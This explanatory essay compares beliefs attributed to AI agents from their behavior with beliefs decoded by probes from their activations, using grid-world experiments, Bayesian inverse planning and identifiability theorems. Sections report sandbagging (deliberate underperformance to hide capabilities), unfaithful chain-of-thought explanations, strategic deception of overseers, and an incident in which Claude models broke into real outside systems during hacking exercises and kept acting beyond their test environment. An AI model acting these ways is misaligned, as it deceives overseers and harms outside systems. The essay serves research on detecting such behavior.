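# Do the beliefs inferred from an AI agent's behavior match what its internals represent?

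## Two ways to say what an agent believes

An AI agent takes in observations and chooses actions over many steps in pursuit of an objective. Many current agents are language models with access to tools. The model reads a description of its situation, writes out some reasoning, and ends with a command that a program carries out. People who build or oversee such agents often need to know what an agent took to be true when it acted. The two main ways to find out are to infer which beliefs would explain its behavior and to estimate its beliefs from the numbers its neural network computes as it chooses an action. The two methods sometimes give different answers about the same agent at the same moment.

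The two are easiest to compare in a grid world, a board of open squares and walls with one square marked as the goal. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI language model with public weights, on boards from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares. A program turned each board into text, the model received all of it, and at every step it chose UP, DOWN, LEFT or RIGHT. A move into a wall left the agent where it was. Suppose the agent has a wall immediately to its right, with the goal somewhere beyond, and it chooses RIGHT. Why would it do that when the text showed the wall?

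### Traces, activations and probes

An agent's policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. Observers rarely see a policy directly. Arghal and colleagues estimated their agent's policy by running it ten times on each board and counting how often it made each move. Observers do see the action trace, the step-by-step record of what the agent observed and did. For the collision with the wall, the trace contains a board, the move RIGHT, and the same board again.

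Activations are the numbers a network computes internally while it processes an input. For GPT-OSS-20B, researchers typically work with a list of 2,880 numbers per token (a word or piece of a word) at a given layer. People can't interpret these numbers by reading them, so researchers train a probe, a small separate model that predicts some fact from the activations, such as whether a given square is a wall. A successful probe establishes decodability, which means that the information can be recovered from the activations, but it doesn't show that the network uses that information. To show causal use, a researcher has to change the activations and see behavior change in the way their supposed content predicts. For example, if some pattern of activations serves as the agent's record of the wall, erasing that pattern should make the agent more likely to walk that way.

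### Attributed, decoded and stated beliefs

An attributed belief is one that an observer assigns to an agent because it best explains the agent's actions. Someone who sees the agent choose RIGHT, and assumes that it is trying to reach the goal, will conclude that it took the square to its right to be open. Inverse planning formalizes this reasoning. A decoded belief is an estimate of what the agent takes to be true, read from its activations. For the same square, a probe would classify the agent as taking it to be open or blocked, usually with a probability. A stated belief is what the agent says is true, in an answer or in its written reasoning. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, collected stated beliefs by asking GPT-OSS-20B questions about its board, such as whether the cell immediately to the agent's right was a wall. Philosophers dispute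 which of the three should count as beliefs, but they come from different sources, so they are worth comparing.

Stated beliefs are the easiest to collect and the easiest to trust too much. Many models write a chain of thought, a passage of step-by-step reasoning, before they answer or act. The network generates both this text and the action by computing activations, picking a token, adding the token to its input and repeating. The reasoning can influence the action because the network processes it on every later step. But nothing in this process ensures that the reasoning describes the computation that produced it, even though it reads as if it does.

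In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) call an explanation faithful if it identifies the causally important factors and correctly describes how they led to the decision. They collect examples of unfaithful explanations. When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, it relied partly on something like a lookup table for sums of numbers near 36 and near 60. Asked how it got the answer, it described adding digit by digit and carrying, and did not mention the lookup. In another experiment, researchers planted an answer in the prompt. Models usually adopted it and wrote a justification, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the planted answer only about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%.

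An omission is weaker evidence than it looks, though. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) points out that any explanation in ordinary language compresses the process behind it, so a text that leaves out a hint may be incomplete without being unfaithful. That seems right, and it matters for the wall example. If an agent writes "the square to my right is open", an observer can compare that statement with the agent's other beliefs, but if the agent never mentions the square, the observer has no statement to compare.

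How far a model's written reasoning lags behind its internals also depends on the task. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict a model's final answer from its activations partway through its reasoning. They also gave the text written up to that point to a second model, which judged whether the reasoning had settled on an answer. On questions that mostly call for recall, the probes could identify the answer long before the text revealed it. On graduate-level science questions, the probes and the second model improved roughly together as the reasoning progressed, most closely for DeepSeek-R1. Written reasoning can therefore track a model's internals, but a reader who has only the text cannot tell whether it does so in a given case.

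In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into real outside systems during hacking exercises. It explained that the models appeared to believe they were in a simulation, a conclusion it drew from their written reasoning. In a fuller assessment that September, the company said it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed on the basis of Claude's statements alone. Its investigators still trusted written reasoning and answers to follow-up questions more than their other evidence, because researchers have the most experience interpreting those two sources.

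### Why belief and goal come as a pair

A different weakness of attributed beliefs is that an observer cannot assign one without also assigning a goal. In the philosophical tradition of Hume and Davidson, a belief and a desire jointly produce an intentional action. *Active Inference* (2026) applies that tradition to AI and concludes that an adequate explanation has to identify both. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) describe belief, desire and action as a triad in which anyone who knows two can often make a good guess at the third.

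An agent might move RIGHT because it believes the square to its right is open and wants to reach the goal. It would make the same move if it believed that square was a wall and wanted to stay put for a turn, since none of its four permitted moves is a wait and it can only stand still by bumping into a wall. One observed action isn't enough to tell which explanation is correct. With animals, an observer can usually infer the desire, because hunger and fear are safe guesses. Smith and colleagues note that we have no such list of drives for language models. The observer must then infer both the belief and the goal from the action alone.

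Even complete observation of an agent's behavior leaves open what the agent wants. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) describes an agent by a reward function R, which represents what it wants, and a planner p, which turns the reward into a policy π. An observer sees at most the policy, and every pair for which p(R) = π fits it perfectly. A planner that always picks the best action for R produces the same policy as one that always picks the worst action for −R. For example, an agent that flawlessly pursues the goal square leaves the same trace on every board as an agent that wants to avoid it and fails at every step. People dismiss the second description because they assume that agents are at least roughly competent, which is reasonable but can't be inferred from the trace.

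Even an observer who knows an agent's goal and can assume the agent is competent may still be unable to tell what it believes. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) gives the example of a medical AI that has correctly learned the effects of two treatments. The AI might have learned either of two models of the disease, which agree on everything anyone has observed but lead to opposite recommendations once a second drug holds the patients' blood pressure fixed. This makes a probe attractive, because it gives an estimate of the belief without requiring the observer to guess the goal first.

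### Four explanations of one collision

The agent may misperceive the wall, because a network can receive the board as input and still represent it poorly. When Arghal and colleagues decoded their agent's representation of the board, they recovered the positions of the agent and the goal approximately, but the walls in much less detail. Some moves that were wrong on the real board were right on the decoded one. An agent that makes such moves is pursuing the goal sensibly, given its inaccurate representation of the board.

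The agent may instead have an aim the observer has not considered. In one version of the task, Arghal and colleagues left a key on the board but removed the door it opened, which made the key useless. The agent still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its suboptimal moves were toward the key. An observer who assumed the agent's only aim was to reach the goal square would have attributed those moves to confusion about the route.

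Alternatively, the agent may represent the wall correctly but fail to use that information. Okcu and colleagues examined three decisions in which GPT-OSS-20B walked into a wall. In all three, the model correctly answered, when asked, that the direction it chose was blocked. This is a small sample, and the questions were asked in a separate run, so they may have elicited information that played no part in the original choice. Still, the answers make it hard to attribute these collisions to the model being unable to tell where the wall was.

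Finally, the agent may be deliberately underperforming, which researchers call sandbagging. It might do this, for instance, to hide a capability that would lead the developer to restrict the model's release. Sandbagging is another case of an unexpected goal, but here the agent also believes that someone is watching and drawing conclusions. Proving it requires showing that the agent had the ability all along. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) did so with models that researchers had trained to do badly unless a password appeared in the prompt. A model counted as sandbagging only if the password repeatably raised its score on some task by at least 10 percentage points and the increase was statistically significant.

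Without a password, the pattern of an agent's errors can sometimes still reveal that it is hiding what it knows. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) borrows a test from forensic neuropsychology, where clinicians look for patients who score worse than guessing, because consistently avoiding the right answer requires knowing it. Similarly, an agent that cannot locate walls should hit them about as often as it would by moving randomly, and one that reliably hits them more often has probably located them. The test misses a good deal of deliberate underperformance, however. When the researchers told small language models to underperform, the models favored particular answer positions instead of avoiding the correct answers, so a score near chance does not rule out that an agent is underperforming on purpose.

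All four agents produce the same trace for a single step, in which the agent chooses RIGHT and the board does not change. They differ in what a good probe for the wall should return and in what would fix them.

| Explanation | Expected reading from a probe for the wall | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| The agent misperceives the wall | Open | Present the board differently, or train the model to read boards |
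| It is after something else | Wall | Clarify the task, or change the training that produced the other goal |
| It does not use what it represents | Wall | Strengthen the step from information to action, for example with more reasoning before the move |
| It feigns incompetence | Wall | Recover the hidden ability, and find out why the agent hides it |

The probe distinguishes misperception from the other explanations but does not distinguish those from one another. That requires more behavioral evidence, which developers can get by moving the key to see whether the collisions follow it, or by changing what the agent gains by failing. If developers misdiagnose the failure, they may choose a fix that doesn't help, such as giving a clearer map to an agent that already represents the wall. If the agent is failing on purpose, extra training may appear to work, and developers may mistake a recovered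 ability for a new one. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) considers a more serious case, in which a model holds back effort on safety work such as reviewing code for vulnerabilities. In that case, developers need the knowledge the model is withholding, and teaching it code review would not reveal that knowledge.

### Misunderstood goals and deception

The same ambiguity can have worse consequences than a lost turn. Suppose someone tells an agent to "reach the exit" and it heads efficiently for the wrong square. It may have misread which square the instruction meant, or it may have understood the instruction and be pursuing something else, and its route would be the same in both cases. Clarifying the instruction should be enough to correct a misreading, but it would change nothing if the agent is pursuing a different goal.

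Deception depends on belief by definition. Smith and colleagues define strategic deception as a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in someone else to bring about some outcome. If an agent tells its overseer that a square is open when it is a wall, the statement can be deceptive only if the agent did not believe it, and is otherwise a mistake. This is hard to settle for a chatbot, because its only actions are further statements. The behavior of an agent that moves around can contradict its words, as when it says the square is open and then carefully walks around it.

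### What a match would involve

An attributed belief and a decoded belief can match more or less completely, but they should at least have the same content. This can be hard to judge when the decoded belief is imprecise. For example, the probes that Arghal and colleagues trained often marked several neighboring squares as the position of the agent or the goal. If a probe shows only that the agent represents a wall somewhere nearby, that neither confirms nor contradicts the claim that the agent believed a particular square was open.

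The two should also agree in confidence. An agent that is 60% sure the square is open and one that is 99% sure may both step right, so an observer learns little from a single step about how sure the agent was. The observer learns more from whether the agent still steps right when a collision carries a large penalty, and can compare that with the probe's probability.

The most demanding requirement is that both beliefs change the same way when the evidence does. If someone deletes the wall from the text, the decoded belief should switch to "open," and an agent that had been walking around the square should start to cross it. Agreement on a single board is much weaker evidence, since a probe and an observer can both get "wall" just because there is a wall.

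Anthropic ran a test of this kind on a stated belief. Claude Mythos 5, one of the models in the hacking incidents, had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation. Investigators added signs that the internet it had reached was real, then reran it from the point where it was about to commit to uploading malicious software. The share of runs in which it wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside its test environment stayed at about 45%. When the investigators inserted a line stating outright that the host was live on the public internet, the model stopped trying to upload the software by that route. So whether the target was real made some difference to what the model did, though apparently only once the evidence left no room for doubt.

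## Inferring beliefs from actions

Inverse planning infers an agent's beliefs and goals from its actions by working out which beliefs and goals would have made those actions sensible. Cognitive scientists developed the method to explain how people understand one another. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) used it to predict which goals people would attribute to animated figures moving through mazes. The paper assumed that each figure could see the whole maze and so had true beliefs about it, which left only the goal to infer. *Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2011) dropped that assumption and inferred beliefs and desires together, which is what an observer of an AI agent needs to do.

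### Working backward from one move

The observer begins by listing the combinations of belief b and goal g that the agent might have. Each combination gets a prior probability P(b, g), which is how likely it seemed before the agent moved. The observer also needs an action model P(a | b, g), the probability that an agent with that belief and that goal would take action a. Bayes' rule combines them:

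P(b, g | a) ∝ P(a | b, g) P(b, g)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The observer multiplies the two numbers for each combination, then scales the results so that they add up to 1.

The action model assumes that the agent is roughly rational. Baker and colleagues made the probability of an action proportional to exp(βQ), where Q is the action's expected value given the agent's beliefs and desires. The number β sets how reliably the agent picks the best option, from choosing at random when β = 0 to almost never making a mistake when β is large. Without some randomness, a single mistake by the agent would reduce the probability of the correct explanation to zero.

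Suppose one of two rooms has coffee and the other has tea, both doors are closed, and the agent goes left. Suppose also that the agent has a 0.9 probability of picking the room that fits its belief and goal. (This means that β times the difference in value between the rooms is about 2.2.) The observer has four combinations of belief and goal to consider.

| Belief | Goal | Probability of going left | Posterior with even priors | Posterior if "coffee" had prior 0.8 |
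|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee is on the left | Coffee | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.72 |
| Coffee is on the left | Tea | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Coffee is on the right | Coffee | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Coffee is on the right | Tea | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.18 |

With even priors, the probability that the agent believes coffee is on the left is 0.45 + 0.05 = 0.5, the same as before the agent moved. The observer has learned only that the agent probably believes the drink it wants is on the left, whether that drink is coffee or tea. But if the observer had already given the goal "coffee" a probability of 0.8, the same step to the left would raise the probability that the agent believes coffee is on the left to 0.72 + 0.02 = 0.74.

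Researchers can rerun an AI agent from the same starting point and watch it make this choice many times, but more observations of the same kind don't help much. With even priors, the probability the observer assigns to the belief would stay at 0.5 however often the agent went left. With a prior of 0.8 on coffee, a second run to the left would raise that probability to 0.79, and further runs would bring it closer to 0.8 but never past it. In this example, the observer can't become more confident about the belief than about the goal.

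It does help to first watch the agent choose with both doors open, when there is no doubt about where the coffee is. If an observer with even priors sees it choose coffee, the probability that it wants coffee rises to 0.9. If the agent later steps to the left with the doors closed, the probability that it believes the coffee is on the left rises to 0.82. This assumes that the agent wants the same thing both times, which is reasonable for an office worker on a given morning but less obvious for a language model given two different prompts.

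The calculation also depends on which combinations the observer lists. Bayes' rule only redistributes probability among those combinations, so an observer could not have used it to discover that Arghal and colleagues' agent was trying to get a useless key unless the list included that goal.

### Using what the agent could see

In a 2011 experiment by Baker and colleagues, the agent is a hungry graduate student on a campus with two parking spots for three food trucks, one Korean, one Lebanese and one Mexican. At first the student can see the Korean truck in one spot, but a building hides the other. The student walks past the Korean truck, looks behind the building, finds the Lebanese truck there, and goes back to eat Korean food. Most people would conclude that the student wanted Mexican food and hoped to find that truck behind the building, even though the Mexican truck never appears.

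The model reaches the same conclusion. A student who liked Korean food best would have stopped at the first truck, and one who liked Lebanese food best would not have turned back. This inference is possible because the observer knows what the student could see at each moment, information that is missing from the coffee example. In the model, the student updates beliefs by Bayes' rule whenever a parking spot comes into view. By the time the student turns back, the observer knows what the student believes about the hidden spot, so turning back is evidence only about the student's desires.

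To test the model, the researchers asked people to rate what the student had believed at first and how much the student liked each truck. The model predicted these ratings substantially better than a version in which the student always knew where the trucks were, or one in which the student's beliefs never changed. *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) later extended the approach to also infer what an agent had perceived.

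These tests measure how people attribute beliefs. They can't show whether the attributions are true, since the student was a colored shape on a screen and had no beliefs. *Acting as Inverse Inverse Planning* (2023) notes that nearly everyone who watches simple geometric shapes move attributes beliefs, desires, emotions and even morals to them. So if people find it natural to attribute a belief to an AI agent, that is poor evidence that the agent represents anything like it.

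In some ways, inferring a language model agent's beliefs is easier than inferring the student's, because the action trace contains all the text the agent received. But the trace doesn't show what information the network encoded from that text. Arghal and colleagues' agent, for example, encoded little detail about the walls.

*Probabilistic Models for Agents' Beliefs and Decisions* (Milch and Koller, 2000) shows how much an observer can infer when it is safe to make strong assumptions. In its fictional example, the United States thinks a vaccine is 80% likely to protect its troops against a weapon, and Iraq may have tested the vaccine itself. A fire at an old Iraqi weapons plant suggests that Iraq has begun work on a missile to carry the weapon, which would be irrational unless its tests had shown that the vaccine fails. The fire is therefore evidence that Iraq believes the vaccine fails,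 and this should make the United States less confident in its own vaccine.

The inference works because everyone in the example knows what Iraq wants. The model also assumes that all parties start from the same prior probabilities and disagree only because they have observed different things. Milch and Koller show how to relax the assumption that goals are known, by adding variables for the observer's uncertainty about them. The assumption of shared priors is harder to relax, and it is doubtful for a language model, whose priors come from training data that the observer has mostly not seen.

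### What actions leave undetermined

Varied evidence separates beliefs from desires in the coffee example, but it can't always do so. Suppose a woman is indifferent between a bet that pays $10 if it rains tomorrow and a bet that pays $10 if it stays dry. If $10 is worth the same to her in either weather, she thinks rain has a probability of 1/2. But if money is worth twice as much to her when it rains, perhaps because she will need a taxi, then she is indifferent when 2 × P(rain) = P(dry), which makes P(rain) equal to 1/3. Economists call a utility function state-dependent when the value of money varies with circumstances in this way.

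Offering her other bets doesn't show which description is correct. A bet that pays x dollars if it rains and y dollars if it doesn't is worth x/2 + y/2 to her under the first description and (1/3 × 2)x + (2/3 × 1)y, or 2x/3 + 2y/3, under the second. The second value is always 4/3 of the first, so the two descriptions rank every pair of bets identically. Her choices reveal only the product of the probability she assigns to each state and the value she places on a dollar in it.

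An AI agent's caution can be ambiguous. An agent that takes a detour around a square may think the square is probably a trap, or may think it probably isn't but treat falling into a trap as a disaster. An observer who knows what penalty the developers attached to traps during training can narrow down the explanation, but only if the agent learned to weigh traps as its developers intended.

Both descriptions of the woman assume that she chooses sensibly. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, by Armstrong and Mindermann, drops this assumption as well. It divides an agent into a reward function and a planner. The planner covers everything that leads from reward to action, including the agent's beliefs and its errors of reasoning.

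Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists do with other theories, doesn't work for choosing among the many pairs of reward and planner that fit the same policy. Any pair that fits the policy is enough to generate it, so describing the pair takes at least about as many symbols as describing the policy. Some absurd pairs take hardly any more. One has a reward of zero for everything and a planner that ignores rewards and follows the policy. Another has a reward for doing exactly what the policy does and a planner that maximizes rewards perfectly. The description people would accept, in which an agent has ordinary wants, some false beliefs and a few bad habits, is probably longer.

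Observers therefore have to make assumptions about how agents reason that can't be checked from behavior alone. The 0.9 in the coffee example was one such assumption. If the agent instead picked the wrong room for its belief and goal with probability 0.9, the same step to the left would lower the observer's probability that the agent believes coffee is on the left from 0.5 to 0.26, given the prior of 0.8 that it wants coffee. This would be unexpected in an office worker, but it is a more serious possibility for an agent that may be underperforming on purpose.

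### Recovering beliefs from a competent agent

An observer has a much better chance of inferring an agent's beliefs correctly when the observer knows the agent's goal and the agent performs well under many different conditions. A thermostat connected to a heater keeps a room at the right temperature, but if someone connects it to an air conditioner instead, it responds to cold by making the room colder. An agent that kept succeeding after changes like this would need to keep track of what affects what. Richens and Everitt turned this idea into a theorem in 2024, and *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026), a survey for mathematicians, presents it.

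In the theorem, a researcher can change the environment in many small ways, such as fixing a variable at some value, flipping it, or hiding part of what the agent would normally observe. The agent knows which change was made and chooses a policy for it. Its regret is the difference in utility between its policy and the best available one. If the regret is at most δ under every such change, then in almost all decision problems of this type the agent's choices determine an approximate causal model of everything in the environment that affects its utility. The model's error is at most γ(δ), which is zero when δ is zero and grows linearly while δ is small. If the agent's regret is always zero, the researcher recovers exactly which variables influence which, and with what probabilities.

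The extraction procedure looks for the points at which the agent switches from one decision to another. Suppose treatment A can only help patients who have a hidden condition, treatment B cures half of all patients, and the agent's utility is the share of patients it cures. The researcher gradually raises the share of patients with the condition until the agent switches from B to A. At that point the agent must expect the two treatments to do equally well. If it switches when 62.5% of patients have the condition, it is choosing as if A cures 80% of those patients, because 0.625 × 0.8 = 0.5. The proof repeats this procedure with many pairs of changes, and each switch gives one equation for one unknown probability.

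The procedure fails if the researcher is wrong about the agent's goal. Suppose the agent counts A's side effects as a loss equal to a tenth of a cure. It would then switch at 62.5% only if it expected A to cure 96% of patients with the condition, since 0.625 × 0.96 − 0.1 = 0.5. A researcher who didn't know about the side effects would still calculate 80%.

The 2024 theorem covers only decisions that don't affect the environmental variables the utility depends on, so it doesn't apply to an agent walking through a maze. A 2025 follow-up, *General agents contain world models*, deals with agents that pursue goals over many steps. As Levine summarizes it, if an agent can achieve a large enough family of such goals, an algorithm can extract the environment's transition probabilities from the agent's policy. These are the chances that a given action in a given state leads to each possible next state.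 For goals that chain n subgoals together, the error in each extracted probability shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, even if the agent usually fails.

To see why longer goals help, suppose that moving right from an icy square succeeds with some probability p. A researcher could let the agent choose between two goals for its next n attempts, succeeding more than k times or succeeding at most k times. A competent agent will choose the likelier goal, so the researcher can vary k until the choice changes and take k/n at that point as an estimate of p. A less competent agent may choose wrongly when the two goals are about equally likely, but should choose correctly when k/n is far from p. What counts as far depends on the standard deviation of the share of attempts that succeed, which falls as 1/√n. If p is 0.7, it is about 0.046 for 100 attempts and 0.0046 for 10,000.

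These theorems don't contradict Armstrong and Mindermann's result, because they assume the researcher knows the goal and has a guarantee that the agent is competent. As Levine points out, recovering both the goal and the model from behavior alone remains impossible without further assumptions. The proof of the 2024 theorem also assumes the researcher has unlimited access to the agent's exact choice probabilities. How many ordinary observations would be enough is an open problem, and it matters in practice, since Arghal and colleagues estimated their agent's policy from ten runs per board.

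The theorems are harder to use for catching an agent's mistakes, because they are most precise about agents whose beliefs are correct. If an agent has low regret under every change, its implied model is close to the real environment. An agent with a badly false belief will have high regret under some changes, which weakens the guarantee. Its individual switch points are still informative, but the researcher can't be sure that they reflect a coherent set of beliefs. The theorems also show only that the agent acts as if it had the recovered model. They don't establish that its activations encode that model.

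### Predicting an agent in a new setting

Often an observer can't change the environment and has only watched the agent in its usual one. Bellot and colleagues worked out which decisions such an observer can still rule out after the environment changes. They assume that the agent maximizes a known utility and is grounded, meaning that its beliefs about the effects of its decisions match the actual effects in the environment where it was observed.

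Their example of a medical AI shows how the bounds arise. The AI has to choose between two treatments after a second drug sets every patient's blood pressure to the same value. In the original data, 40% of patients already had that blood pressure. Among them, treatment 1 cured everyone and treatment 0 cured half, which contributes 0.2 to treatment 1's average advantage over all patients. For the other 60%, nobody has seen what either treatment does at the new blood pressure. The AI could believe that treatment 1 would cure all of them and treatment 0 none, or the reverse, so this group could contribute anything from −0.6 to +0.6. The AI could therefore believe that treatment 1's total advantage is anywhere from −0.4 to 0.8, and the observer can't rule out either choice.

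The general rule is simple when the AI has no further information about individual patients. Write z for the new blood pressure and Y = 1 for a healthy patient. The observer can rule out treatment 0 exactly when

P₁(Y = 1, z) > P₀(Y = 1, z) + 1 − P₀(z)

where P₁ and P₀ are the probabilities observed under each treatment. Here the left side is 0.4 and the right side is 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8, so the condition fails. If more than two-thirds of patients had already had that blood pressure, with the same cure rates among them, the condition would hold. These bounds can't be improved without extra assumptions. Whenever the condition fails, there are two world models that fit all of the observed behavior and recommend different treatments.

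Bellot and colleagues also calculate the range for treatment 1's advantage under more realistic assumptions. If the AI's beliefs about the original environment may be off by up to 0.1 on a standard measure of the distance between probability distributions, the range widens to between −0.55 and 0.88. The AI may also have learned a proxy for health, much as agents trained on the video game CoinRun, where the coin was always at the end of the level, learned to head for the end instead of the coin. If at least 90% of patients who are healthy by the official measure are also healthy by the AI's own, the range is −0.64 to 0.82. If the observer knows nothing about how the two measures are related, the range is −1 to 1, so the observed behavior doesn't help predict the advantage at all.

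The observer also can't rule out any decision, whatever the AI did before, if the AI knows only that something affecting blood pressure has changed, and not how. Observing an agent that is grounded in several environments narrows the range of possible decisions, as does knowing something about the causes at work. A developer who wants to predict an agent should therefore watch it under varied conditions, because a longer record from the same conditions leaves the same gaps.

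Some beliefs can't be inferred from behavior even in the familiar environment. One example is whether the AI believes a particular patient would have done equally well as a member of a different social group. This belief is about something that didn't happen, and behavior barely constrains it. Bellot and colleagues prove that when the outcome is measured from 0 to 1, the range of possible answers always has a width of 1 and includes "no difference". An observer could therefore never tell from behavior whether the AI sees its own decisions as fair or unfair in this sense.

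### ToMnet and false beliefs

All of these methods require someone to write down how agents turn beliefs into actions. In *Machine Theory of Mind*, Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018) instead trained a neural network, ToMnet, to learn this from agents' behavior. ToMnet learned to predict the next actions of many different agents moving around grid worlds. One part of the network summarized an agent's behavior in past games, another summarized the current game so far, and a third used both summaries to make the prediction.

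The best-known experiment was a version of the Sally-Anne test, which psychologists use to test whether children understand that other people can have false beliefs. In the children's version, a person leaves an object in one place, someone else moves it while that person isn't looking, and the child has to say where the person thinks it is. The agents in the grid world could see only a 5-by-5 window around themselves. Each agent saw its favorite object, walked away to touch another square, and then had to go back for the object. Sometimes the objects swapped places just as the agent reached the other square. The agent became much less likely to go back to the old location if the swap happened within view, but a swap out of view didn't affect its next move.

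ToMnet's input showed the entire board, including every swap, yet it predicted that agents would ignore swaps they couldn't see. It did so even when its training had included no swaps. Its predictions were less sharp than the agents' real behavior, because it predicted that distant swaps would have some influence. Still, it had learned, without being programmed to, to distinguish its own information from the information available to the agent.

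To have ToMnet report what an agent believes as well as predict where it will go, the researchers trained the agents themselves to output a probability for each object's location, calculated from the same internal state that produced their moves. ToMnet then learned to predict these outputs from the agents' movements alone. This was in effect an early comparison of inferred beliefs with a readout of an agent's internals, and the two largely agreed on which swaps an agent had missed.

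Two facts weaken this agreement as evidence. ToMnet was trained on examples of the same readout it was later tested on, and the readout had no influence on what the agents did. Rabinowitz and colleagues expected that the method would not scale in that form, because real-world observers seldom have such direct access to others' beliefs and cannot predict an agent's beliefs about everything. Some differences between agents also barely affected their behavior, so ToMnet could hardly distinguish agents with 7-by-7 views from those with 9-by-9 views, though it could easily tell an agent with a 3-by-3 view from one with a larger view.

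### Motivations and outlooks in a text game

In *Behavioral Inference at Scale*, Starace and Soule (2025) ran a much larger test with language model agents. Llama 3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, played a text adventure on a 10-by-10 grid. The prompt for each game gave it one of 36 profiles, each combining one of four motivations (wealth, safety, exploration or speed) with one of nine "belief systems". The game offered choices designed to reveal both. For instance, a heavy golden idol should tempt an agent motivated by wealth and put off one motivated by speed. The researchers then trained classifiers on the records of several thousand games and tested whether they could identify the profiles used in games outside the training data.

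The classifiers identified the agent's motivation in 98–100% of cases, where guessing would give 25%. The best classifier identified the belief system in 34.0% of cases, compared with 11% for guessing. Starace's (2026) doctoral dissertation on the project, *Which Truths to Tell*, gives 49% instead. Neither account explains the difference, though the paper documents its data and methods in more detail. Even at 49% accuracy, a classifier would be unreliable about any particular agent.

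The experiment's belief systems are the nine moral alignments of the game Dungeons & Dragons, from "lawful good" to "chaotic evil". In the terms of inverse planning, these are closer to goals than to beliefs. The experiment didn't test whether the classifiers could infer an agent's beliefs about facts, such as whether a door is locked, so it doesn't show that beliefs are harder to infer from behavior than goals.

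The experiment illustrates that some motives are easier to infer from behavior than others. An agent may help a stranger out of kindness, because the rules require it, or to maintain some sort of balance, and the game record looks much the same in each case. Cruelty and betrayal have fewer explanations. The classifier correctly identified 59.4% of chaotic evil agents but only 23.2% of lawful neutral ones, and it tended to label agents "true neutral" when the evidence was ambiguous.

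Some of the failures may also come from the labels. The researchers knew which profile they had put in the prompt, but not whether the model had adopted it. In one of their examples, a chaotic evil agent is offered power over helpless prisoners and reports the abuse to the authorities. The scoring system rated this 0.9 out of 1 for consistency with the profile, though a classifier would have little basis for inferring an evil profile from such behavior. Starace and Soule kept only games with an average score of at least 0.7, but that filter relies on the same scoring system. They acknowledge that they can't tell whether the information is absent from the behavior or their classifiers failed to find it.

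The near-perfect score for motivations also needs qualifying, because the classifiers received the moves and the text of the game, including questions that the agents asked. An agent that asks what a scepter is worth reveals its interest in wealth before it acts.

For anyone monitoring AI agents, the most useful result is that the classifiers did much worse when a different model played the game. Starace and Soule tested the same classifiers, without retraining, on games played by three other language models. Accuracy fell to 59–64% on motivations and 11–22% on belief systems. For the largest of the three, Llama 3.3-70B, the classifier labeled 99% of games "lawful good", although a separate judge found that this model played its roles as faithfully as the others. The classifiers had learned how one model's profile shows up in its behavior, and this didn't carry over to the other models. An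 observer could not have detected the failure from the classifiers' output, so a developer who replaces the model inside an agent would need to test the classifiers again.

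## Decoding beliefs from activations

To decode a belief, researchers have to choose what to look for, but they don't have to guess the agent's goal. For the agent that walked into a wall, they might look for whether the square to its right was blocked. They run the agent on many boards and record its activations at one layer and one token, such as the last token before it names its move. They label each recording 1 if the square was a wall and 0 if it was open. Then they fit a probe that predicts the label from the recording, and test it on boards they didn't use for fitting.

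### How a probe turns activations into a probability

The usual choice is a linear probe. If x is the list of activations, the probe computes

p = σ(w · x + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and a constant b, and converts the total into a probability between 0 and 1. For GPT-OSS-20B, w would contain 2,880 weights. Fitting the probe means choosing the w and b that minimize the average loss over N recordings with labels y:

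L = −(1/N) Σ [y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

This loss is high for confident mistakes. If the probe gives a wall a probability of 0.9, the recording adds about 0.1 to the sum when the square is a wall and 2.3 when it is open.

A linear probe's weights define a direction in the space of possible activations, and the probe measures how far along that direction the recorded activations lie. A nonlinear probe adds a small hidden layer between the activations and the answer. It can find patterns that no single direction captures, but it also does more computation of its own.

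### Whether the probe did the work

A probe can score high because the network computed the answer or because the probe learned to compute it. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, examined this with part-of-speech tagging, which means labeling each word as a noun, a verb and so on. Their probes read activations from ELMo, an early language model. As a control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and trained probes to predict those tags instead. ELMo can't have learned an arbitrary tag for "cat", so a probe that predicts it must have memorized it. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between the score on the real tags and the score on the random tags the probe's selectivity.

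A linear probe got 97.2% of the real tags right and 71.2% of the random ones, for a selectivity (the gap between the two scores) of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of only 4.5, because it was much better at memorizing the random tags. Shrinking the hidden layer to 10 units lowered the score on the random tags to 80.6% and left the score on the real tags at 97.2%.

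Control tasks don't perfectly isolate the probe's contribution. When *Probing via Prompting* (2022) ran a control task on a network with random weights, accuracy dropped substantially, so accuracy on the control task also depends on the activations. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks are unlike real language because they give each word a fixed tag, whereas a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb. Still, a probe that does nearly as well on random labels as on real ones gives little evidence about the network.

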